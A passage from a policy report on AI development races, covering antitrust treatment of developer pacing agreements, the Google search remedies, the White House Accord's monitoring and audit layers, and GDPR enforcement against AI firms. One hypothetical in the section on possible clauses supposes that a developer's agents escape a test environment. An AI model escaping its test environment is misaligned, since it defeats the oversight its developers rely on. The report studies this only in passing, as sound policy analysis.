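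The agencies generally spend more on safety than would be best for their joint profits, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others. In an example worked out from Tsoy's profit formula, two agencies sell similar trips and one cuts its costs by a quarter. That agency's profit before the cost of the safety work rises by about 63 percent, while its rival's falls by 21 percent. About a third of the safer agency's gain is therefore profit taken from its rival. The chance to take business from rivals makes companies safer here, whereas in Gan's model it makes developers go too fast.

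However, the provider may spend too little on safety, because its fees bring in only part of what that work is worth to the agencies. Competition among a developer's customers therefore does not reliably make the developer more careful. Tsoy considers only smaller failures, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and not catastrophic risks.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction. Customers do not want a product that misbehaves, so safety is often hard to separate from quality, and fierce competition should lead developers to prevent many kinds of accident. But the paper argues that developers neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers who would notice a rude chatbot cannot tell whether its developer has studied how to control a far more capable system.

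The case for keeping several developers is also political. The same paper cites a warning that a company with a decisive advantage could turn its economic dominance into political control. Rivals check one another, even when they behave badly. An employee who objects to one company's practices can move to another, and a government that regulates several developers can compare what they report. With a single developer, the government would depend on that company's account of its technology, and perhaps on the technology itself.

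People also disagree about whether AI tends towards monopoly. A *natural monopoly* is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could, such as a town's water supply. Frontier AI looks a little like this, because training a model is very expensive and the developer can then sell it to many customers. But several developers sell competing models, and Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that followers can keep up. If AI is not a natural monopoly, a government that wanted a single developer for safety would have to keep newcomers out for as long as the danger lasted.

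### The search case against Google

The largest recent American case shows how slowly courts can affect the prize. The government sued Google in 2020, and four years later a federal court in Washington found that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. Google did this through exclusive contracts with companies that distribute search engines, such as browser makers. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) puts the cost of these contracts at tens of billions of dollars a year.

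By the time Judge Amit Mehta had to choose a remedy for Google's search monopoly, people had begun to ask chatbots questions they used to type into Google. He explains in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the remedies had become as much about generative AI as about search. They were meant to keep Google from using its dominance in search to gain dominance in AI. Google objected that AI products were outside the markets it had monopolized, but Mehta applied the remedies to those that answer questions on a wide variety of topics.

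The judgment bars Google for six years from signing exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. Google must also supply some of its search data and results to qualified competitors. Judge Mehta names OpenAI as a company that would have no trouble qualifying.

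The government had also asked the court to make Google sell Chrome. A sale would have been a *structural remedy*, which changes what a company owns, whereas a *behavioral remedy* changes only what it may do. Mehta refused to order the sale. He also declined to ban all payments for distribution, because he expected a ban to harm third parties. Google can therefore keep sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, though the government has asked the appeals court to reverse that decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

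In September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, made a similar choice when she refused to order Google to sell its advertising exchange and the software publishers use to sell advertisements. She accepted most of the behavioral remedies the government had proposed, as Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reports.

Selling Google's browser or its advertising exchange would not have changed the number of racers, because neither develops frontier models. To change that number, a court would have to divide Google's AI research itself. This would add a developer, which makes the race more dangerous in both Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors. Separating the whole AI division from the rest of Google would keep the number the same, but the division would lose the search profits that can pay for its research.

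The remedies that Mehta did order mainly make winning the race worth less to Google, because it cannot sign exclusive contracts to put Gemini on phones. They may also help rivals such as OpenAI to reach customers and earn money, which could keep some of them in the race for longer. Both effects are probably small, because the ban on exclusive contracts lasts only six years and applies only to Google.

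The effects are also slow to arrive. The data and search results were still not ready to share on October 30, almost a year after the judgment (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November a technical committee advised the court that Google could supply AI companies with search results and still prevent *grounding*, the use of those results as the basis for a chatbot's answers (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The appeal court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

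By then, more than six years will have passed since the government sued, while Gan's whole race takes 18 months. A developer that expects a short race can reasonably ignore a remedy that might come several years later, however strict it is.

### Partnerships and European platforms

Large technology companies can also gain influence over a developer without buying it. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three also supply these developers with computing power. In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a study of these partnerships. They warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, and could make it costly for a developer to change its supplier of computing power. In March 2025 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership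 with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had not gained control of the company.

Neither step changed the prize or the number of racers. A stricter policy could raise or lower that number. If an authority barred a cloud company from buying the developer it supplies, the developer would stay independent. If it also barred the cloud company from investing, a developer without its own data centers might have to leave the race. An authority that cared only about competition would see that exit as a failure, but in Gan's model it would make the race safer.

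European cases can be as slow as American ones. In 2019 the European Commission fined Google €1.49 billion for contracts that restricted rival advertising on other companies' websites between 2006 and 2016. A court annulled the fine in 2024. Digiday reports that on November 12, 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended that it set that judgment aside and send the case back. The court has yet to decide. The EU's Digital Markets Act is meant to avoid such delays by giving the largest platforms a list of duties in advance, so that the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse of dominance each time.

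In December 2025 the Commission also used ordinary competition law to open an investigation into Meta's new rules for WhatsApp, which barred other companies' general-purpose chatbots but left Meta's own assistant available. The investigation alone does not change the prize or the number of racers. An order to admit the other chatbots would reduce the prize for Meta, because it could no longer reserve WhatsApp's users for its own AI. It would also give Meta's rivals more customers and revenue, and they could spend some of that revenue on developing AI faster.

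## Agreements among rivals to slow down

Suppose the two bus companies agree that neither will drive faster than 30 miles an hour. The street becomes safer, and neither company loses passengers to the other. But every journey takes longer, and passengers can't switch to a faster bus. The same limit would be an ordinary traffic rule if the city council had set it, but because the companies set it themselves, a court might see it as rivals agreeing to give customers a worse service.

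A *cartel* is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, usually by fixing prices or producing less. An agreement among AI developers to slow down resembles a cartel because each developer promises to hold back something its customers want if the others do the same. Developers may therefore break competition law if they write the rules for a slowdown themselves.

The law also makes such an agreement harder to keep. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, a penalty of 3 was enough to stop either developer from racing. Developers could write a penalty like this into a contract, but courts do not enforce contracts that competition law forbids. The members of an unlawful pact would have to trust each other, even though each could gain by breaking it.

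### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the law only to unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways, as Holland & Knight explains.

Some agreements among rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or restrict output, are illegal *per se*. A plaintiff only has to prove that the rivals made the agreement, and the companies cannot defend themselves by showing that they meant well. Their executives can go to prison, and customers who sue can recover three times their losses.

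Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also has benefits, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction could have achieved the same benefits.

Which of the two tests a court applies often depends on whether a restriction is *ancillary*, meaning that it belongs to a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary for it. Suppose two developers build a shared laboratory to test models for dangerous abilities, and each promises not to copy what it learns there about the other's models. The laboratory could hardly work without that promise, so the promise is ancillary. If the two developers agree to stop training for six months without any joint project, the restriction is *naked*, and a court is likely to treat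 it as illegal per se.

Concern for safety is a weak defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that barred its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, and held that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had refused to represent more poor defendants until the city raised their pay, even though they argued that higher pay would improve representation.

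Both groups stood to earn more from their agreements, whereas a developer that pauses may lose revenue. A court could treat an AI pause more leniently for this reason, but a developer cannot count on it. Holland & Knight expects that once a court finds that an agreement is naked, even a very strong safety argument will probably fail.

The rule of reason is an imperfect fit for agreements to slow down, because courts applying it mainly count benefits to competition and customers, while slowing down mostly protects people who may never buy the product. Developers could argue that a safer model is a better product, but this argument is weaker for rare catastrophes, which customers seldom consider when they buy.

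Congress has given some joint research limited protection under antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and standards organizations. Ventures that notify the government also face lower damages (Abbott, 2026, *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission*). Customers who proved losses of $100 million could recover that amount from such a venture, instead of the usual $300 million.

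The act protects joint research by companies but generally does not cover promises to do less research separately. A shared testing laboratory could qualify, but a cap on what each developer trains in its own data centers probably could not. The protection for standards covers only the organization that writes them, so participating companies can still face triple damages.

### The European test

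The European Union's main rule against cartels is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines how it would apply to 14 proposed forms of cooperation among AI companies. The rule covers informal understandings as well as contracts, and companies can break it by making an agreement they never carry out. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and American developers with European customers can face them too.

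Article 101 prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or by their effect. A restriction *by object* is so likely to harm competition that the authority need not prove any effect. Examples are price fixing, limits on output, and payments to a rival to delay a product. Article 101 also lists agreements that limit technical development or investment, and a cap on computing power for research would limit both.

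Unlike an American company facing a per se charge, a European defendant can in principle still ask for an exemption, though Hua and Belfield warn that restrictions by object rarely get one. The companies have to prove that they meet four conditions:

- **The agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress.** Developers would have to argue that safer progress counts, and to substantiate how large and how likely the benefit is. Nobody can yet measure how much danger a month's delay removes.
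- **Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.** Guidelines that the European Commission adopted in 2023 allow some benefits that consumers share with the rest of society. Since a catastrophe would also hurt a developer's customers, this condition may be easier to meet than its American equivalent.
- **The restriction is indispensable.** The companies must explain why they could not have achieved the same result alone. Gan's model supports them here, because one developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.
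- **Enough competition remains.** During a joint pause, developers could still compete on the price and quality of their existing models, but they would have stopped competing to build better ones.

The fourth condition is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a common rule. Any serious rival that stays outside the agreement can win the race, but if every rival joins, the agreement may eliminate too much competition to qualify for the exemption.

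A European case about car exhaust shows how broadly the Commission interprets the ban. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Between 2009 and 2014, the two companies and Daimler had discussed cleaning diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue, and had agreed on the size of the tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. Each thereby assured the others that it would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

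The carmakers were the first cartel the Commission punished solely for restricting technical development, and it reduced their fines because the case was the first of its kind. They had not fixed prices or divided up customers. AI developers that agreed on a cap for research would also be promising not to use their technology to the full.

Competition among the carmakers would have made the air cleaner, so their agreement harmed both their customers and the public. In an AI race, however, competition can add to the danger, and an agreement to slow down might protect the public. Developers could use this argument to ask for an exemption, but it is less likely to persuade the Commission that they have not restricted competition at all.

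The case also shows why officials may distrust technical talks between rivals. The Commission told the carmakers they could standardize the opening of the AdBlue tank and discuss the quality of the liquid, but they broke the law when they agreed to do no better than the minimum. AI developers could misuse safety talks in the same way, by agreeing on a set of tests and promising each other not to do more. Customers would then have no safer model to choose, and the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for would stop.

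In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the country's largest carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay devices that reduce smog. The companies settled before trial, so no court decided whether the accusation was true.

### Five possible clauses

A pacing agreement could range from an exchange of warnings to a complete halt. The table gives the likely legal treatment of five clauses. These are estimates, because no court has ruled on any of them for AI developers and much would depend on the exact wording.

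| Clause | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Lawful if it stays technical | Lawful if it stays technical |
| Common safety tests | Probably lawful under the rule of reason | Probably lawful if voluntary and open to all |
| A shared threshold for releasing models | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| A cap on computing power for research | Probably illegal, perhaps per se | Probably a restriction by object, with a small chance of exemption |
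| A joint pause | Probably illegal per se | Probably a restriction by object, with a small chance of exemption |

Suppose a developer finds that its agents have escaped from a test environment, and it tells its rivals how to fix the flaw that let them out. This is lawful, because each company still makes its own decisions about products and prices. The legal risk rises if the developer adds that the fix will delay its next model until March, because its rivals then know that they can wait too without falling behind. Hua and Belfield count exchanges that reduce uncertainty about a competitor's behavior as restrictions by object.

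In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals that pace their development need to find out quickly if one of them speeds up. Sharing that information carries antitrust risk, because a cartel needs the same kind of information to catch members who cheat. An independent evaluator could tell each company only whether the others had kept to a limit, without passing on their plans. Abbott recommends independent administrators and anonymous data for other exchanges between competitors. These safeguards would make the exchange less risky, but they would not make the limit itself legal.

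Common safety tests resemble ordinary technical standards. Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argues that shared methods for testing models and reporting incidents usually help competition, because they give customers and smaller companies more certainty. A test could still be unlawful if its purpose were to exclude rivals, for instance by requiring equipment that only the largest developers own. European officials view a standard more favorably if any company can help write it and none has to follow it, but a voluntary standard cannot serve as a common limit on speed.

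Under Amodei's plan, developers might agree that a model able to exploit software flaws by itself must meet certain safety conditions before they develop it further or release it. If an independent tester publishes the test results and each developer decides alone how to respond, the legal risk is fairly low. If the developers promise one another not to release the model, a court could treat this as a restriction on output. They would have a reasonable defense if the agreement were part of a joint safety program and applied only to dangerous models. An agreement that covered only release would do less to slow the race, because developers could keep using the unreleased model to build its successor.

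A cap on research computing power is the closest of the five to the common rule in Gan's model, which limits the share of computing power that each developer spends on improving its models. Developers could say that a cap does not reduce output, because it frees computing power to serve customers. Gan describes the same shift, but warns that his model leaves out prices and demand, so it cannot show that customers would be better off. He thinks his results support treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices, though they do not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

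A joint pause is the hardest clause to defend, because customers have to wait for better models and may get nothing in return. A narrow pause would have a better chance. If several developers discovered the same security flaw, they might stop work until they had repaired it together. They could argue that the pause was ancillary to the repair.

In an agreement among rival developers, the clauses most likely to slow a race are also the most likely to be illegal. Developers can instead lawfully ask Congress for a limit together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that rivals do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly lobbying for a law, even one that would reduce competition. If Congress then capped research computing power, developers would be obeying the law by keeping to the cap. But they could not lawfully agree to follow the same cap while they waited for Congress to act.

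### The dispute over a waiver

In his September 12 essay, Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An antitrust waiver is official permission for rivals to coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid. Officials and competitors objected within days.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. According to The Indian Express, he was giving his personal opinion. He thought the companies wanted barriers to new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a small group of companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver. His company competes with theirs, so he has an interest in the outcome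 too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some members of Congress also feared a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

This objection matters even to someone who cares only about safety. If the largest developers wrote rules that smaller ones could not afford to follow, the eventual winner would face less competition and gain a larger prize. This would not speed up the race while every developer kept to a common rule, because none could get ahead. But it would give developers more reason to cheat, and more reason to race once the rule ended.

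Other critics said that a waiver was unnecessary. Mondaq, which carries articles by law firms, quotes several. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same years, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also suggested that the existing rules were sufficient and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. As of September 17, none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

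OpenAI's position was close to theirs. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and that the three did not need a waiver to talk about it.

Amodei and his critics may disagree less about the law than it appears, because they are partly discussing different things. Lehane was defending talks about safety and Kanter was defending legitimate collaboration, but neither claimed that the law lets rivals agree on how fast to develop AI. The article on Mondaq makes a similar distinction. It says that sharing warnings about threats resembles the exchanges officials already accept, but that talks about release dates, investment in training and the pace of innovation are much riskier.

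Kanter's point that companies can make safe products without coordinating is more doubtful. A developer can test its own model more carefully without help, but it cannot make its rivals' models safe or stop them from taking the lead while it waits.

If officials took Amodei's request literally, the waiver would not be enough either, because it would cover only conversations. Developers could discuss a limit but not adopt one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

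Even a broad antitrust exemption would only permit developers to agree to slow down. For the agreement to last, Congress would also have to make its terms enforceable or impose separate penalties for breaking them. Congress would also need to stop developers from using the exemption to coordinate prices.

### Guidance and its limits

Developers have less official guidance than they had a few years ago. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under the guidelines' *safety zone* for joint research, the agencies would not normally bring a case if at least three other independent groups could do similar research. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, when Khan still led the FTC.

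The old safety zone would not have protected an agreement among rivals to slow down. It did not cover agreements that are illegal per se, and it protected a collaboration only if several capable rivals stayed outside, whereas an agreement to slow the race needs those rivals to join.

On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidelines, and accepted comments until April 24. In his comment, Abbott asked the agencies to promise in such guidelines that they will not normally challenge joint research, common safety tests, or the sharing of technical information about privacy and security. The promise would not cover naked agreements on price or output, so a joint pause would probably remain illegal.

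Abbott argues that uncertainty about the law deters useful projects, which seems plausible for safety testing. But he also wants to protect companies that cooperate to obtain land, electricity and data centers, which could help developers build faster. Guidelines written this way would make it easier for rivals to cooperate on speeding up than on slowing down.

Developers face less legal risk in sharing warnings because of a 2014 policy statement from the FTC and the Justice Department. It said that companies were unlikely to break the law by exchanging technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion and ways to block it. The statement did not cover exchanges about prices, output or business plans. In 2015 Congress went further and passed a temporary exemption for companies that share such technical information, which set a precedent for narrow waivers. Woodward said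 in September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI.

A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed agreement. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. But letters and guidelines only describe how officials plan to use their own powers. A judge may find them persuasive, but only a statute can prevent a state or a customer from suing.

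On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

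The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement. Their main evidence is that the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. American courts require more than similar behavior by competitors, and the companies can reply that their leaders were only expressing opinions. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from employees of AI companies, but it asked the government to act, and the law generally protects such requests.

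The case could discourage developers from slowing down even if the companies win. It gives a developer that wants to pause a reason not to discuss its plans with rivals, since a plaintiff could use the discussion as evidence. If the race is a stag hunt, where each developer would hold back if it were confident that the others would too, the lawsuit makes it riskier for them to build that confidence.

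The legal position was still unsettled in November. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from a proposed class action by AI users. This appears to be the subscribers' case, and the ruling does not decide whether the companies made an agreement. On November 17 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. The FTC has also begun investigating several leading AI companies, but over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers.

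### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, the most prominent agreement among American developers, does not mention speed. Under the accord, six companies promise to adopt four layers of control, described in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for hacking and for biological or chemical threats. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and outside auditors will assess it independently. A committee of independent board members will review the audits and make sure the company corrects any problems.

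The companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement.

The president's support does not protect these meetings from competition law. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise gasoline prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorized it. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The risk is probably small if the companies discuss only safety controls, but would rise if they began discussing release dates.

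Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because an audit changes no term in the formula for a developer's hurdle, which stays at 8.3 percent a month.

Audits could make development safer without slowing it, for example by making safety research more productive. Gan calculates that if each month of safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent, provided developers kept to their old speed. But they respond by increasing the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tests, this response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

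These calculations may understate what audits can do, because the developers in Gan's model already know how dangerous their systems are. Real developers disagree about this, and an audit might persuade an optimistic one to hold back. Audits could also help rivals check whether everyone was keeping to an agreed pace. The accord provides for neither use, since it sets no pace and does not require companies to publish audit results.

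The companies write in the accord that it may make sense to turn its four layers into law over time. Such a law could penalize a developer that skipped an audit, but each developer would still decide how fast to build its next model.

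## Limits on collecting and using data

Data-protection law already applies to every developer that uses Europeans' personal data, whether or not its rivals agree to any limits. It restricts the data developers may learn from but not how fast they may work. If the law bans the use of some personal data, every developer that relied on it has less to learn from, and those with better data lose more of their advantage.

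European regulators have kept AI products off the market for weeks or months. There is little sign that they have slowed development of the most capable models, though data rules may affect which companies can compete.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's main data-protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers information about identifiable people, even if that information is public. Web pages contain names, opinions and personal stories, so a developer that trains a chatbot on them has to follow the GDPR.

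The developer first needs a *lawful basis* for using the data. The GDPR lists six, including consent. Developers cannot ask everyone who appears on the web for consent, so they often rely on *legitimate interest* instead. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities, sets out three conditions for doing this with AI. The developer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, such as building a chatbot. It must also need the data and have no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends partly on what people could reasonably expect when they put something online.

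*Purpose limitation* restricts the reuse of data. For example, a company that collected information to run a service or let people communicate has to consider, before training a model on it, whether the new use fits the original purpose (ilsoftware.it, *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso*, 2026). The rule mainly restricts companies that hold a lot of old data.

People can also object to the use of their data and, under certain conditions, have it erased. A developer can easily remove a post from a dataset before training, but afterwards there may be no separate copy to delete, because the post has slightly changed many of the numbers inside the model. The EDPB therefore suggests that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can object first.

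Legal assessments and objection forms are mostly a fixed cost, which a developer pays whether its next model takes 12 months or 18, so they hardly change its incentive to hurry. A dispute with a regulator can delay a launch in Europe while research continues. A waiting period delays the use of one dataset, but the developer can train on others in the meantime.

Training on less data can make a model worse, but losing a small share of the data has little effect. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind estimated how a language model's errors in predicting text fall as it trains on more text. In their formula, the part of the error that depends on the amount of data is proportional to 1/*D*^0.28, where *D* is the amount of text. Removing a tenth of the text raises this part of the error by about 3 percent, and removing half raises it by 21 percent. The formula treats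 all text as equally useful, so it would understate the effect of losing rare data, such as conversations that reveal where a chatbot fails.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2023). On April 12, the Garante offered to lift the order if OpenAI met its conditions by the end of the month (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). These included informing people properly and having a lawful basis for training on users' data. ChatGPT returned on April 28 (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*).

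Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks. The order covered only their data, so OpenAI could keep developing models with its other data. The more lasting effect was a change to the product. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that users could now exclude their data from training. Each user who opts out removes a little data from the feedback loop in which more users lead to a better product.

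In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate lawful basis. A court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court ruled on which authority should have handled the case, not on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. When a company operates across Europe, the authority in the country of its main European establishment leads the case. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed the case over.

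In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) find the court's reasoning unpersuasive. They warn that Ireland may have no power over what OpenAI did before its Irish subsidiary gained this status. If so, no authority could punish that conduct, and a foreign developer could launch a product before choosing its regulator.

Developers have little reason to fear such a fine. The Garante's decision came 23 months after ChatGPT's launch, longer than the whole race in Gan's model, and the court then canceled the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that no other European authority had issued a final decision about the launch by March 2026. PPC Land reports that only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases from 2018 to 2023 led to a fine, though a large developer probably attracts more attention than the average company.

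### Meta's pause

In June 2024, after pressure from Ireland's data-protection authority, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. When Meta resumed in May 2025, it gave people clearer notices and better ways to object. It also removed identifying details from the data and filtered the models' output, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

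Meta kept developing models during those 11 months, releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. It built Llama 4 without European posts, though outsiders cannot tell whether those posts would have made the model better or brought it out sooner. However, Meta postponed the EU launch of its AI assistant, which arrived there only in March 2025.

The Irish authority went further against X, the social network whose posts xAI used to train its chatbot Grok. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. xAI has since released several versions of Grok that are more capable.

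In all these cases the developer kept its other data, its computing power and its customers in other markets. A regulator could reduce the incentive to race by shutting a developer out of a market large enough to make winning noticeably less valuable. A four-week ban in Italy is far too small to do that, and even exclusion from the whole EU might not be enough if a developer expects the winner to gain power as well as profit.

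### Losing the model

An order to delete a model is a more serious threat than a fine. The EDPB's opinion, which the Irish authority requested while Meta's plan was on hold, says that authorities can require a developer to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and authorities may consider its cost and whether retraining the model would solve the problem.

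The opinion also leaves developers a way to keep a model they trained unlawfully. If the model contains no personal data by the time it is deployed, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation and that the earlier breach should not affect that operation. The developer can still be fined for the training. This weakens the incentive to use data lawfully from the start, but the standard is strict because the chance that anyone could extract personal data from the model, even by accident, must be insignificant.

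If personal data remains in the model, the businesses that use it may also be at risk. They are expected to check where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. Those that take this seriously may avoid a model trained on data of doubtful origin, which would hurt its developer sooner than a regulator could.

American regulators have made companies delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 it reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from a weight-loss app for children. Neither company developed frontier models, which would cost far more to retrain.

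Whether the threat of deletion makes a developer more careful depends on how likely an order is. Suppose a developer can spend one month removing doubtful data before training, and an order to delete the finished model would set it back six months. If each month of delay does about the same harm, the extra month is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an order by more than one in six, or about 17 percentage points. Fines and the cost of retraining would make caution more attractive. But an order that came two years later would set the developer back by less than six months, because it would probably have replaced the model by then. European authorities have seldom punished AI developers, so few developers are likely to think the risk is as high as one in six.

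Even a well-enforced order would slow only the developer that received it, while its rivals carried on.

### Whether privacy rules favor large companies

If it cost every developer €5 million a year to comply with data-protection law, a company with €50 million in revenue would spend a tenth of its revenue on compliance, while one with €5 billion would spend a tenth of a percent. A fixed cost can therefore drive out small companies and leave the market to large ones. IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) makes this case for start-ups in Central and Eastern Europe, which would benefit from the looser rules it asks for.

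Even if small developers dropped out, the number of frontier developers would probably not change. Training a frontier model already costs so much that a few million euros in legal work is unlikely to affect who can afford it.

The opposite argument is that privacy rules hurt large companies most, because they have the most data. A developer without a social network loses nothing when Meta cannot use its users' posts. The Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, quoted in Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans' data to Big Tech*, says that looser rules would let Google, Meta and Microsoft use almost everything they have collected. If he is right, the present rules stop these companies from turning a large user base into a lead in AI.

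Both arguments can be correct, because different rules hurt different companies. Purpose limitation mainly restricts companies that hold old data they could reuse. Consent requirements favor companies that people use every day, because those companies can ask with an on-screen message. A newcomer that collects data from other companies' web pages has no direct contact with the people it would need to ask.

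Most of the evidence on the GDPR's market effects comes from websites, apps and advertising. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the largest, including Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, although some effect remained among advertising suppliers.

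*Before and after GDPR* (2021) found little lasting change among the companies that track people in mobile apps. It measured concentration on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means that fewer companies dominate. Concentration rose from 0.112 in 2017 to 0.115 in 2020. With popular apps weighted more heavily, it fell from 0.071 to 0.067. These figures don't support the claim that the GDPR produced a monopoly, though comparing two dates cannot show what would have happened without the law.

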